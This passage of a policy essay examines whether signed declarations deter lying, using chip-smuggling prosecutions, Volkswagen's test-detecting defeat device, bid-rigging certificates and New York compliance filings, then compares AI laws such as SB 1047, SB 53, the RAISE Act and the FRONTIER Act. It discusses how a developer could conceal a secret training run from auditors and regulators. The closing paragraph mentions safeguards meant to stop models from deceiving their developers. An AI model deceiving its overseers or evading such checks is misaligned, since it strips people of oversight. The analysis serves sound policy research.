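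In March 2026 prosecutors charged English, Zheng and Matthew Kelly with conspiring to smuggle the chips. The prosecutors' evidence includes text messages in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China and said that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

The second case is much larger. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors say that the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents naming the buyer as the end user, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Super Micro is not a defendant, but one of the defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board. Another,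 Ruei-Tsang Chang, worked in its Taiwan office, and the third, Ting-Wei Sun, was an outside broker.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025 and allegedly found thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. In December the conspirators used some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was still a fugitive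 when prosecutors announced the charges.

Both sellers had documents naming a false customer. In the first case, the seller's staff and the chipmaker asked questions, and the servers were never shipped. In the second, a senior insider allegedly wanted the sales to go through, and the scheme lasted long enough to move $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks of 2025. The certificates seem to have mattered less than whether the people who received them were free to question them.

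### What if the signer is abroad?

American law makes it a crime to lie to the bureau from anywhere in the world, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but a court can't imprison someone who stays out of reach. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, so a signer there will probably never stand trial. This brings *c*, the chance of punishment after discovery, close to zero. For the executive in the earlier example, cutting that chance from 50% to 2% would reduce the expected penalty from $6 million to $240,000.

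The people prosecutors arrest are usually in the United States. English had signed for Thai companies but lived in Atlanta. All four defendants in another Nvidia case were also living in the country, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. None of the three people charged in the Super Micro case is described as an executive of the company that claimed to be the end user.

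Foreign courts sometimes fill the gap. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over the sale of AI servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). But this depends on a government that wants to enforce the controls, and China's has little reason to punish a Chinese company for obtaining chips that the United States tried to withhold.

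The bureau can cut a foreign company off from American goods without arresting anyone. This is a serious threat to a manufacturer with a thousand employees, but not to a firm that someone registered last month to buy one batch of servers and can abandon after the purchase.

The burden therefore falls on the seller, which has American staff and assets. In February 2026 the bureau announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for exports to a listed company. In 2025 it imposed a $95 million penalty on the software company Cadence Design Systems. Both cases were about the sellers' own conduct rather than a buyer's lie, but they give every seller a reason to take doubts about a buyer's certificate seriously. American officials have reportedly found gaps in how Nvidia vets its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).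 The weakness of relying on sellers is that they earn money from each sale and know far less than the buyer about where the goods will go.

An AI developer's chief executive who signs in their own country is easier to punish than a foreign buyer. But rival developers in different countries would have the same difficulty as the bureau in punishing a foreign signer.

### What can a certificate do if the signer does not fear it?

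One use of a signed certificate is as evidence against people within reach of the law. English's two certificates record who made specific claims about where the servers were going, and when, so nobody has to reconstruct a private conversation to learn what was claimed. They could also help prove intent, because someone who signs for two different Thai companies in six months can hardly explain the first certificate as a misunderstanding.

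The paperwork also gave other people something to investigate. The order named a Thai customer, which the chipmaker could try to verify. In the Super Micro case, the servers were in Southeast Asia according to the documents, so auditors and inspectors knew where to look. The alleged conspirators had to build thousands of replicas and change their labels, which took more people and left video evidence.

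A bare denial from an AI developer, such as "We have not trained such a model", lacks this advantage because it gives an inspector no address to visit and no serial numbers to compare. A declaration would be easier to test if it also listed where the developer's chips were and what they had been used for, because an inspector could find specific entries to be false.

Finally, a government can refuse the next licence without catching the signer or proving a crime, but it has to be willing to refuse. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), a House of Representatives committee reported in 2023 that the bureau approved most requests to send sensitive technology to Chinese companies, even though the companies were likely to break their promises not to share it with China's defence industry. The bureau has since become much stricter with companies on its main blacklist, the Entity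 List. It says it granted them only 16 new licences in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the previous administration. It is also extending licence requirements to more of the places that smugglers use. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries will need a licence, with some exceptions.

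The threat of refusal works because a buyer of chips or engines usually wants more of them. An AI developer that already has its chips and data centres may not need anyone's further permission to train a model, so a regulator that stopped trusting its declarations would have to find something else to withhold.

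## What happened when people signed that something had not been done?

Officers who sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates mostly affirm something, but some other rules make people sign denials, which are closer to a declaration that a developer has not trained or deployed a model. In the United States, carmakers deny that their cars contain software that cheats emissions tests, and bidders for federal contracts deny that they have colluded. Financial firms in New York certify each year that they meet the state's security rules, which amounts to denying that they have serious gaps. Investigators have caught companies making false statements of all three kinds.

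### What did Volkswagen have to declare?

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which it must apply for again each model year. Under EPA's *Information requirements* (2011), the application must list every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part or software that adjusts the emission controls in response to something it senses, such as speed or temperature. The carmaker must justify each device and explain why it is not a "defeat device", roughly one that weakens the controls in ordinary driving without a good reason, such as protecting the engine. A company representative also signs a statement that the cars comply with all the rules.

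Volkswagen's applications included another signed statement that, to the best of the group's "information and belief", nothing it had installed to meet the emission standards would cause pollution that posed an unreasonable risk to public health, beyond what the standards allowed. The qualifier referred to the company's belief, not the signer's, so an employee who knew nothing about the software could have signed honestly even if the company was lying.

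The software detected the official test, which follows a published pattern of speeds. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls on fully only during testing. Volkswagen left the software off the list of devices. The EPA had asked for the right information but had no way of noticing that an item was missing.

### How long did the lie last?

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that its employees had agreed to deceive American regulators and customers from about May 2006 to November 2015. The false applications began with model year 2009 cars and continued for about seven years. The group sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States.

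The engineers had turned to the software because they could not design a diesel engine that met strict new American emissions limits and would also attract enough buyers. Some objected in autumn 2006. That November a senior manager heard what the software did and told the team to go ahead with it and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers explained the software to two more managers because they suspected it was damaging exhaust systems by leaving cars in test mode on the road. Both told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. The engineers then improved the software so that it also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, because nobody does so during a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators it was an improvement.

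The silence at Volkswagen lasted nearly nine years, which is strong evidence that a large conspiracy need not leak soon. The engineers who objected took their concerns to their managers, and when the managers overruled them, nobody went to the regulators. If people had decided independently whether to speak out, like the 15 managers in the earlier example, the chance of such a long silence would have been practically zero.

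### How did road tests expose it?

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, and it expected the cars to be clean. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the official test allowed.

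Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, asked the company to explain the difference, then asked increasingly detailed questions. Managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and staff blamed the difference on driving patterns and technical problems. In April 2014 a manager saw a presentation that included the fines Volkswagen could face if regulators found out. As at HealthSouth, the prospect of punishment did not lead to a confession, probably because confessing would have exposed years of earlier lies.

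The regulators threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script that would have kept the software secret at a meeting in California the next day. One employee disobeyed and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently in the test and on the road. Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, nearly 18 months after its staff learned of the road tests. The regulators did not have to prove a crime for their threat to work, as was also true of threats to refuse export licences.

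Volkswagen's admission covered only the smaller of two engines. On 2 November the company publicly denied that its three-litre engines contained software that altered emissions "in a forbidden manner". Seventeen days later, representatives of its subsidiary Audi told the EPA that these engines had at least three undisclosed devices, and conceded under questioning that one was a defeat device. Regulators exposed this lie within days, rather than years, because they already knew what to ask.

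When the EPA selects a design for investigation, the carmaker must show to the agency's satisfaction that the design does not unnecessarily weaken the emission controls, according to the rule as reprinted by J. J. Keller Compliance Network. A regulator with a similar power over AI developers could demand a full account of the chips without first proving that a training run had happened.

In September 2015 the EPA also told carmakers that it would add tests whose pattern they could not predict. By January 2017 it had accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. Volkswagen's software had worked because the company knew exactly how the EPA would test the cars. A declaration would have the same weakness if inspectors checked it only at listed sites, on dates announced in advance.

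### Who went to prison?

Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of the roughly $11 billion it had already agreed to spend compensating customers and reducing pollution.

Two employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software, got 40 months and a $200,000 fine in August 2017 and appealed that October, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the American office that dealt with environmental regulation, got 84 months that December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. He had faced 11 charges and up to 169 years, Fortune (2017) reports, but prosecutors dropped most of the charges when he pleaded guilty.

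ClickOnDetroit's *Former Volkswagen executive sentenced to 7 years in prison* (2017) reports that Schmidt was sentenced to five years for conspiracy and two for violating the Clean Air Act, and fined $400,000. Both prison terms were the maximum. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to put a false statement in a required document, to leave out something material, or to cause another person to do either. The people behind a false statement can therefore be prosecuted even if an innocent colleague signed it.

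Federal agents arrested Schmidt in Miami, and Liang was living in California. Fortune reported that by December 2017 American prosecutors had charged eight current and former executives, five of whom were still at large. Germany generally does not extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union, so most of the managers could avoid an American court by staying at home.

German courts have been much slower. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, got four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, got two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences, including one year and three months for Heinz-Jakob Neusser,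 as AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025) reports. The convictions are under appeal.

Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive during most of the fraud, has denied any criminal responsibility. His trial began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident. The court has since suspended the case because he is not fit to stand trial. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* also reports that prosecutors dropped cases against eight of the eleven suspects in another group in return for payments. One of the eight, reportedly a former head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary, paid €48,500. Prosecutors have opened 34 cases over alleged false testimony.

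The last of the large Volkswagen diesel trials in Braunschweig opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Four trials are now running, and the court has scheduled hearings in the last one until December 2028, more than 13 years after Volkswagen confessed. An executive who expected this kind of delay would have much less to fear from a false declaration than the maximum sentence suggests.

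### Why make bidders deny colluding when collusion is already a crime?

In bid rigging, companies that should be competing for a contract agree in advance who will win it. The others bid too high or do not bid at all. Under American antitrust law, an individual can go to prison for up to ten years for rigging bids. Bidders for many federal contracts must also sign a statement that they have not done so. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Solicitation provision* requires the statement when an agency plans to award a fixed-price contract, with exceptions such as small purchases and utilities whose rates are set by law.

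Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* (1985), the bidder certifies three things:

1. It arrived at its prices independently, "without, for the purpose of restricting competition, any consultation, communication, or agreement" with a competitor. This covers the prices themselves, how the bidder calculated them and whether it would bid.
2. It has not knowingly disclosed its prices to a competitor, and will not do so before the government opens the bids or awards the contract.
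3. It has not tried to persuade another company to bid or not to bid in order to restrict competition, and will not try.

The certificate combines statements about the past with promises that cover only the short period before the award. The signer must be the person responsible for the prices, or someone whom the responsible people have authorised in writing to certify that they did not collude. Under the rules, some acts do not count as disclosure. For example, a company does not break the second statement merely by publishing a price list, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Evaluating the certification* (2026). Such details make an honest bidder less likely to refuse to sign.

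A bidder that cannot truthfully make the second statement may delete it and explain what it disclosed. The agency then decides whether the disclosure was meant to restrict competition or had that effect. If a bidder deletes either of the other statements, the agency must reject the bid.

Governments have several reasons to want such a certificate. Sales staff who read it learn exactly what the law forbids, so they can hardly claim later that they thought talking with a rival was harmless. A false certificate can support charges of making a false statement or defrauding the government, in addition to the antitrust charge. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also requires a contracting officer who suspects that a certificate is false to report it to the Attorney General. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends that governments use these certificates.

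There is very little evidence that the certificates reduce collusion. The federal government uses the same form for so many contracts that there is no obvious group of similar bidders who did not have to sign to compare with those who did. Bid rigging is also secret, so a fall in known cases could mean companies were colluding less or hiding it better. No study seems to have overcome these problems.

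The certificates do not stop every cartel. In 2018 three South Korean companies agreed to plead guilty to rigging bids to supply fuel to American military bases in South Korea, in a scheme that lasted about ten years. They paid about $236 million in total. The civil part of the settlement covered false statements to the government about their agreement not to compete, and resolved a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act. American prosecutors charged seven people the following year.

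A certificate might even make a cartel harder to break up. Antitrust authorities rely heavily on leniency, under which the first company to confess escapes prosecution for the cartel. If its employees have also signed false certificates, they have another crime to confess and need to know that leniency covers it. An engineer who had signed an internal denial of a secret training run would face the same problem.

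### Why did New York drop a criminal penalty?

The New York State Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. In December 2015 it proposed a rule on the systems that banks use to detect money laundering and block payments to people under sanctions. Each bank's chief compliance officer, or someone in an equivalent role, would have had to certify every year that the systems met the rule. An officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certificate could have faced criminal penalties.

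Much of the objection was to the word "incorrect", which seemed to cover honest mistakes. These systems check enormous numbers of payments, and a compliance officer may not control the budget for them. Banks and compliance officers argued that the threat of criminal penalties would drive good people out of compliance work. In the final rule of June 2016, the department removed the criminal penalty, let the board of directors certify instead of an officer, and limited the certification to what the signer knew.

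This resembles the problem of the honest executive who refuses to sign because a court might punish them by mistake. However, the objections came from people who would have been at risk, and nobody tested whether compliance officers would have left. Liars could still be punished after the change, because New York already had a law against knowingly filing a false document with a public office, and the department kept its existing powers.

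### Does it help to let people admit a violation?

The department's cybersecurity rule, which took effect in 2017, originally required the chair of the board or a senior officer to certify every year that the company complied. A company that did not comply had no form it could honestly file, so it could either certify falsely or file nothing and wait for the regulator to ask why.

Some companies certified when they should not have. Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, paid $1.5 million in 2021 after failing to properly investigate or report a March 2019 breach of an employee's email account. The department's examiners discovered the breach during a routine examination in 2020. National Securities, a broker, paid $3 million in 2021 after several breaches. It had certified that it complied in 2019 although it had not fully introduced the extra login checks the rule required. Robinhood Crypto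 paid $30 million in 2022 for failings under both the cybersecurity rule and the money-laundering rule, after certifying that it complied with both. That penalty covered many other failings, so it does not show how much a false certificate alone would cost.

These cases were probably easier to bring than a perjury case, because the department could penalise a company for an incorrect certificate without proving that the signer had lied. But in all three cases the company paid, and the department announced no penalty for the person who signed.

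In November 2023 the department changed the form. A company must now file one of two documents each April. It can certify that it materially complied with the rule the previous year, with records to support this. Otherwise it must acknowledge that it did not, list the sections it failed to meet, describe the failures, and say when it will fix them or confirm that it has. The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign either document.

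The acknowledgement reduces *G*, the gain from lying, by making the truth less costly. Suppose filing nothing would cost an executive $10 million, because the regulator would assume the worst, but acknowledging a gap with a plan to fix it would cost $4 million. The expected penalty for a lie in the earlier example was $6 million, so the executive would lie if the only alternative was silence, but would tell the truth if acknowledging the gap was an option.

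This works only if the regulator treats companies that admit a failure more leniently than those it catches. It also suits security gaps especially well, because a company can usually fix them. A developer cannot undo a finished training run, although it could delete the model or agree not to use it.

### How do the cases compare?

| Case | What the company denied | Who signed | What exposed the lie | How long it took | Who was punished |
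|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Having software that cheated emissions tests | A company representative | Road tests, then an employee who ignored a script | About 7 years from the first false applications | The company, and two employees jailed in the United States; German convictions under appeal |
| South Korean fuel suppliers | Colluding on bids | Representatives of the bidders | A whistleblower's lawsuit exposed false statements | About 10 years | The companies; seven people charged |
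| Residential Mortgage Services | Breaking the cybersecurity rule | The board chair or a senior officer | A routine examination | Over a year from the breach | The company |
| Robinhood Crypto | Breaking the cybersecurity and money-laundering rules | A senior officer or the board | An examination and investigation | Certified for 2019, penalised in 2022 | The company |

The table includes only lies that somebody discovered, so it probably makes discovery look quicker and more likely than it is. It also leaves out everyone who decided not to break a rule because they would have had to sign.

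Examiners who could enter the mortgage lender's offices and read its records found its breach fairly quickly. The two lies that lasted longest were about conduct that regulators did not routinely observe, and regulators do not routinely observe covert training runs either. Volkswagen was in one respect easier to catch than an AI developer would be, because anyone with the right equipment could borrow one of its cars and measure the exhaust. Outsiders have no such access to a model that a developer uses only internally.

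## What must AI developers now state, and who answers if it is false?

In 2024 California came close to making AI developers certify facts about their models under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers dropped the idea, much as New York's financial regulator had dropped its criminal penalty for compliance officers. Three states have since passed laws that make developers disclose more about their most capable models. These laws penalise companies that mislead the public or the state, but apparently none requires a designated executive to sign.

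### What would SB 1047 have made executives sign?

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version of the bill. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone make a biological weapon that caused mass casualties and doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have certified the determination under penalty of perjury and sent it to a new state office.

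A developer that could not rule out such capabilities had to follow a list of safeguards and certify every year that it was complying. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, and later drafts also required it to be signed under penalty of perjury.

The bill would have barred a developer from starting to train a model while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. A similar rule applied to releasing a model. An officer who signed the annual certificate of compliance would therefore have been stating that the company had not started training or released a model in breach of these rules. This may be the closest an American AI bill has come to requiring a senior executive to declare what a company has refrained from doing.

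However, the denial would have been hard to disprove. Whether a risk is unreasonable is a matter of judgement, and a prosecutor would have had to show that the officer did not believe what they signed. A statement that the developer has trained no model above a given size is much clearer.

### Could an honest mistake have led to prison?

Critics in the startup world warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie. The bill also protected a developer that made a good-faith error about a model's safety, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the developer met the bill's other rules. This protection did not cover a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination.

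Wiener was mostly right, but California's perjury law gave the critics some support. The state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to one the signer knows is false. Courts still require criminal intent, so an honest belief is a defence. But developers had to make the safety determination before training, when nobody could know what the model would be able to do. An executive who certified that determination without qualification had some reason to worry, since perjury in California carries two to four years in prison. The same executive could more safely swear that the company had not started a particular training run, because they could check.

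In August 2024 Wiener replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, though a senior officer would still have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Since the criminal penalty was already gone, the veto is weak evidence of whether politicians would accept personal liability for a false statement.

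The laws that followed dropped the requirement for an officer's signature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign approaches up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills did not gain support, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

### What does California's SB 53 forbid developers to misstate?

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It requires three main kinds of statement from large frontier developers, which it defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million:

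1. A public "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. This means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The company must follow its framework.
2. A public transparency report whenever the company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one.
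3. A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company sends this to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The word "misleading" covers half-truths like Samuel Bronston's. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Someone who sincerely but carelessly believes a false statement is therefore not protected, which makes SB 53 stricter than perjury law in this respect.

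Nobody has to sign any of these documents. The company pays any penalty, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The act also forbids smaller frontier developers to lie about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to large developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that weakened an earlier draft by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception and removing risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosures.

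In the earlier example, a false declaration was worth $500 million to a company, which had a 15% chance of being penalised for it. If the penalty were a single $1 million fine, the expected cost would be $150,000. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion excluding labour, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million.

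### Would SB 53 cover a lie about a secret training run?

Suppose a large developer promises its rivals not to train a model above a certain size, then secretly trains one for its own research. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The quarterly summary covers assessments of internal use, but the act does not require a list of the models in use or in training, so if the company never assessed the secret model, it would have nothing to summarise. The company might then be breaking its own framework, which must cover the risks of internal use, but the state would have to learn about the model before it could act.

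If a company tells a journalist that it has trained no such model, the statement does not clearly break SB 53 either. The attorney general would have to argue that the statement was about catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk. The company could reply that it was talking about a model's size, not danger.

A developer can give its denial legal force by promising in its framework not to train above a certain size. Falsely claiming to have followed the framework would then be a violation punishable by a fine. The company could still drop the promise, but it would have to publish this material change and a justification within 30 days. Rivals would at least learn of the change, though possibly a month after training began.

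Critics also doubt that the state would discover a lie. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) views SB 53 more favourably, as a law based on trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims, though it also calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. The critics seem to be right about covert training runs, because SB 53 provides for no routine inspections and the state would have to suspect something before it started to check.

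### What do New York and Illinois add?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed a good deal from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to the California law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

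New York also requires a public framework, transparency reports and regular confidential summaries of risk assessments. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) note in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that New York's act explicitly forbids materially false or misleading statements in what developers send to the regulator. The company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

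The RAISE Act might not cover some secret training runs. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that SB 53 does not have. The act would not cover a model that a company trained in Texas and used only in its San Francisco office.

The new office that will oversee developers in New York is part of the Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act does not require a form like the department's cybersecurity certificate, but the department has experience with such forms.

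The Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its main addition to what California and New York require is an independent audit of a large developer's safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the rest of the act as closely modelled on the California and New York laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. As in New York, only the attorney general can enforce it, and the act expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If a rival paused its own training because it believed a developer's false report, it could not sue under either state's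 act, though it might still try an ordinary fraud claim.

An auditor with access to a company's records is more likely than a regulator to notice a large amount of unexplained computing. But an auditor checking whether the company followed its own framework has no particular reason to look for a model the company says does not exist.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against telling developers exactly how to make a model safe, but a weaker one against making them state whether they have trained a model, since that question stays relevant as the technology changes.

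### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how developers can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that follow the safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. Signing the code commits the company but does not expose any executive to personal punishment.

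The AI Act itself comes closer to requiring a denial. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations of training. If all developers comply, silence means that no new model has reached the threshold. A company that fails to report such a model breaks the law without signing or saying anything false. But the duty applies to models for the European market and may not cover one that a company keeps entirely to itself.

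The possible fines are also much larger than in the American states. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Developers have faced these fines since August 2026.

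### Who would sign under the federal FRONTIER Act?

In July 2026, Republican members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a national law with Democratic support. The bill started with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress had not passed it by early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report or to knowingly convey a false impression in one, even through true statements. But a transparency report is due only when a company releases a model, so the ban would not cover a false denial about an unreleased model.

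Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The bill's own ban on false statements does not cover these summaries, but lying in one could still be a crime under the general false-statement offence. The bill could therefore expose executives to prison even though it does not mention them.

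The company is liable for the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation until the company corrected it, leaving the report uncorrected for six months could cost the company about $180 million.

The people the bill would require to sign are outsiders. Every large developer would have an auditor check each year whether it had followed its framework, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess their safety at least every six months. The senior person at that organisation would certify that its report was accurate and left out nothing material. The developer would then report to the government on the findings and any other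 details the regulator wanted. The bill does not require an officer of the developer to sign the developer's report, although a material misrepresentation in it could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

This reverses the Sarbanes-Oxley system, where the company's own officers must certify first and auditors check them. The outside assessors would have a right of access to the developer's records, systems and staff, so their signatures might be more reliable than an executive's. However, they can certify only what they have seen, and a developer that hid a training run from the government would presumably hide it from them too. An executive who had ordered the run could say nothing and let the assessor sign an inaccurate report.

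The bill also requires each large developer to register with the Commerce Department every year. A developer without a current registration could not train, release or operate a frontier model. The form requires the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but not a list of its models. A false entry would cost the company $10,000 a day.

### Prison for the training run itself

Executives could go to prison under another part of the FRONTIER Act. The secretary of commerce could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order, or directs someone else to break it, would face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The company could owe up to $10 million a day.

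This would punish carrying out the training run rather than lying about it. It requires wilfulness, unlike the responsible corporate officer doctrine, so prosecutors would still have to prove what the chief executive knew.

Developers would find it difficult to avoid the order by relabelling their work because, unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on the model's outputs. The order could not support an ordinary agreement to slow down, because issuing it requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts at most 45 days, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding and renews it. A six-month halt would therefore need at least one renewal.

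The bill does not require anyone at the company to certify that the halt has taken place. A signed declaration seems like an obvious addition, since the order would already define the forbidden conduct and name the model. With that requirement, an executive who ignored the order would have to lie to a federal agency to conceal it, giving prosecutors a second charge that might be easier to prove.

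The bill would also stop states from requiring such declarations. States could not impose new duties on AI developers to disclose information about training or deployment where this relates to catastrophic risk, but they could still enforce general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

### Signatures without penalties

On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They signed publicly, which none of the laws described here requires, but nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. An executive whose company breaks it may be embarrassed but has probably not committed a crime, because the accord contains only promises.

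| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must an executive sign? | Who faces its penalties? | Does it require a denial of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 version | Vetoed after amendment | Yes, each year for some models | The company, and a signer who committed perjury | Yes, for models with unreasonable risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Apparently not | The company | No |
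| Illinois law | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 | Apparently not | The company | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act and code | In force; the code is voluntary | No | The company | No, but silence can imply one |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No, but auditors must | The company, and anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order | No |
| White House accord | Signed | Yes, voluntarily | Nobody | No |

### What happened in the first disputes?

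In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated its hacking ability as "high". The company's framework called for extra safeguards on highly capable models, to stop them from deceiving their developers or acting against their wishes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said its tests suggested that this model could not, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

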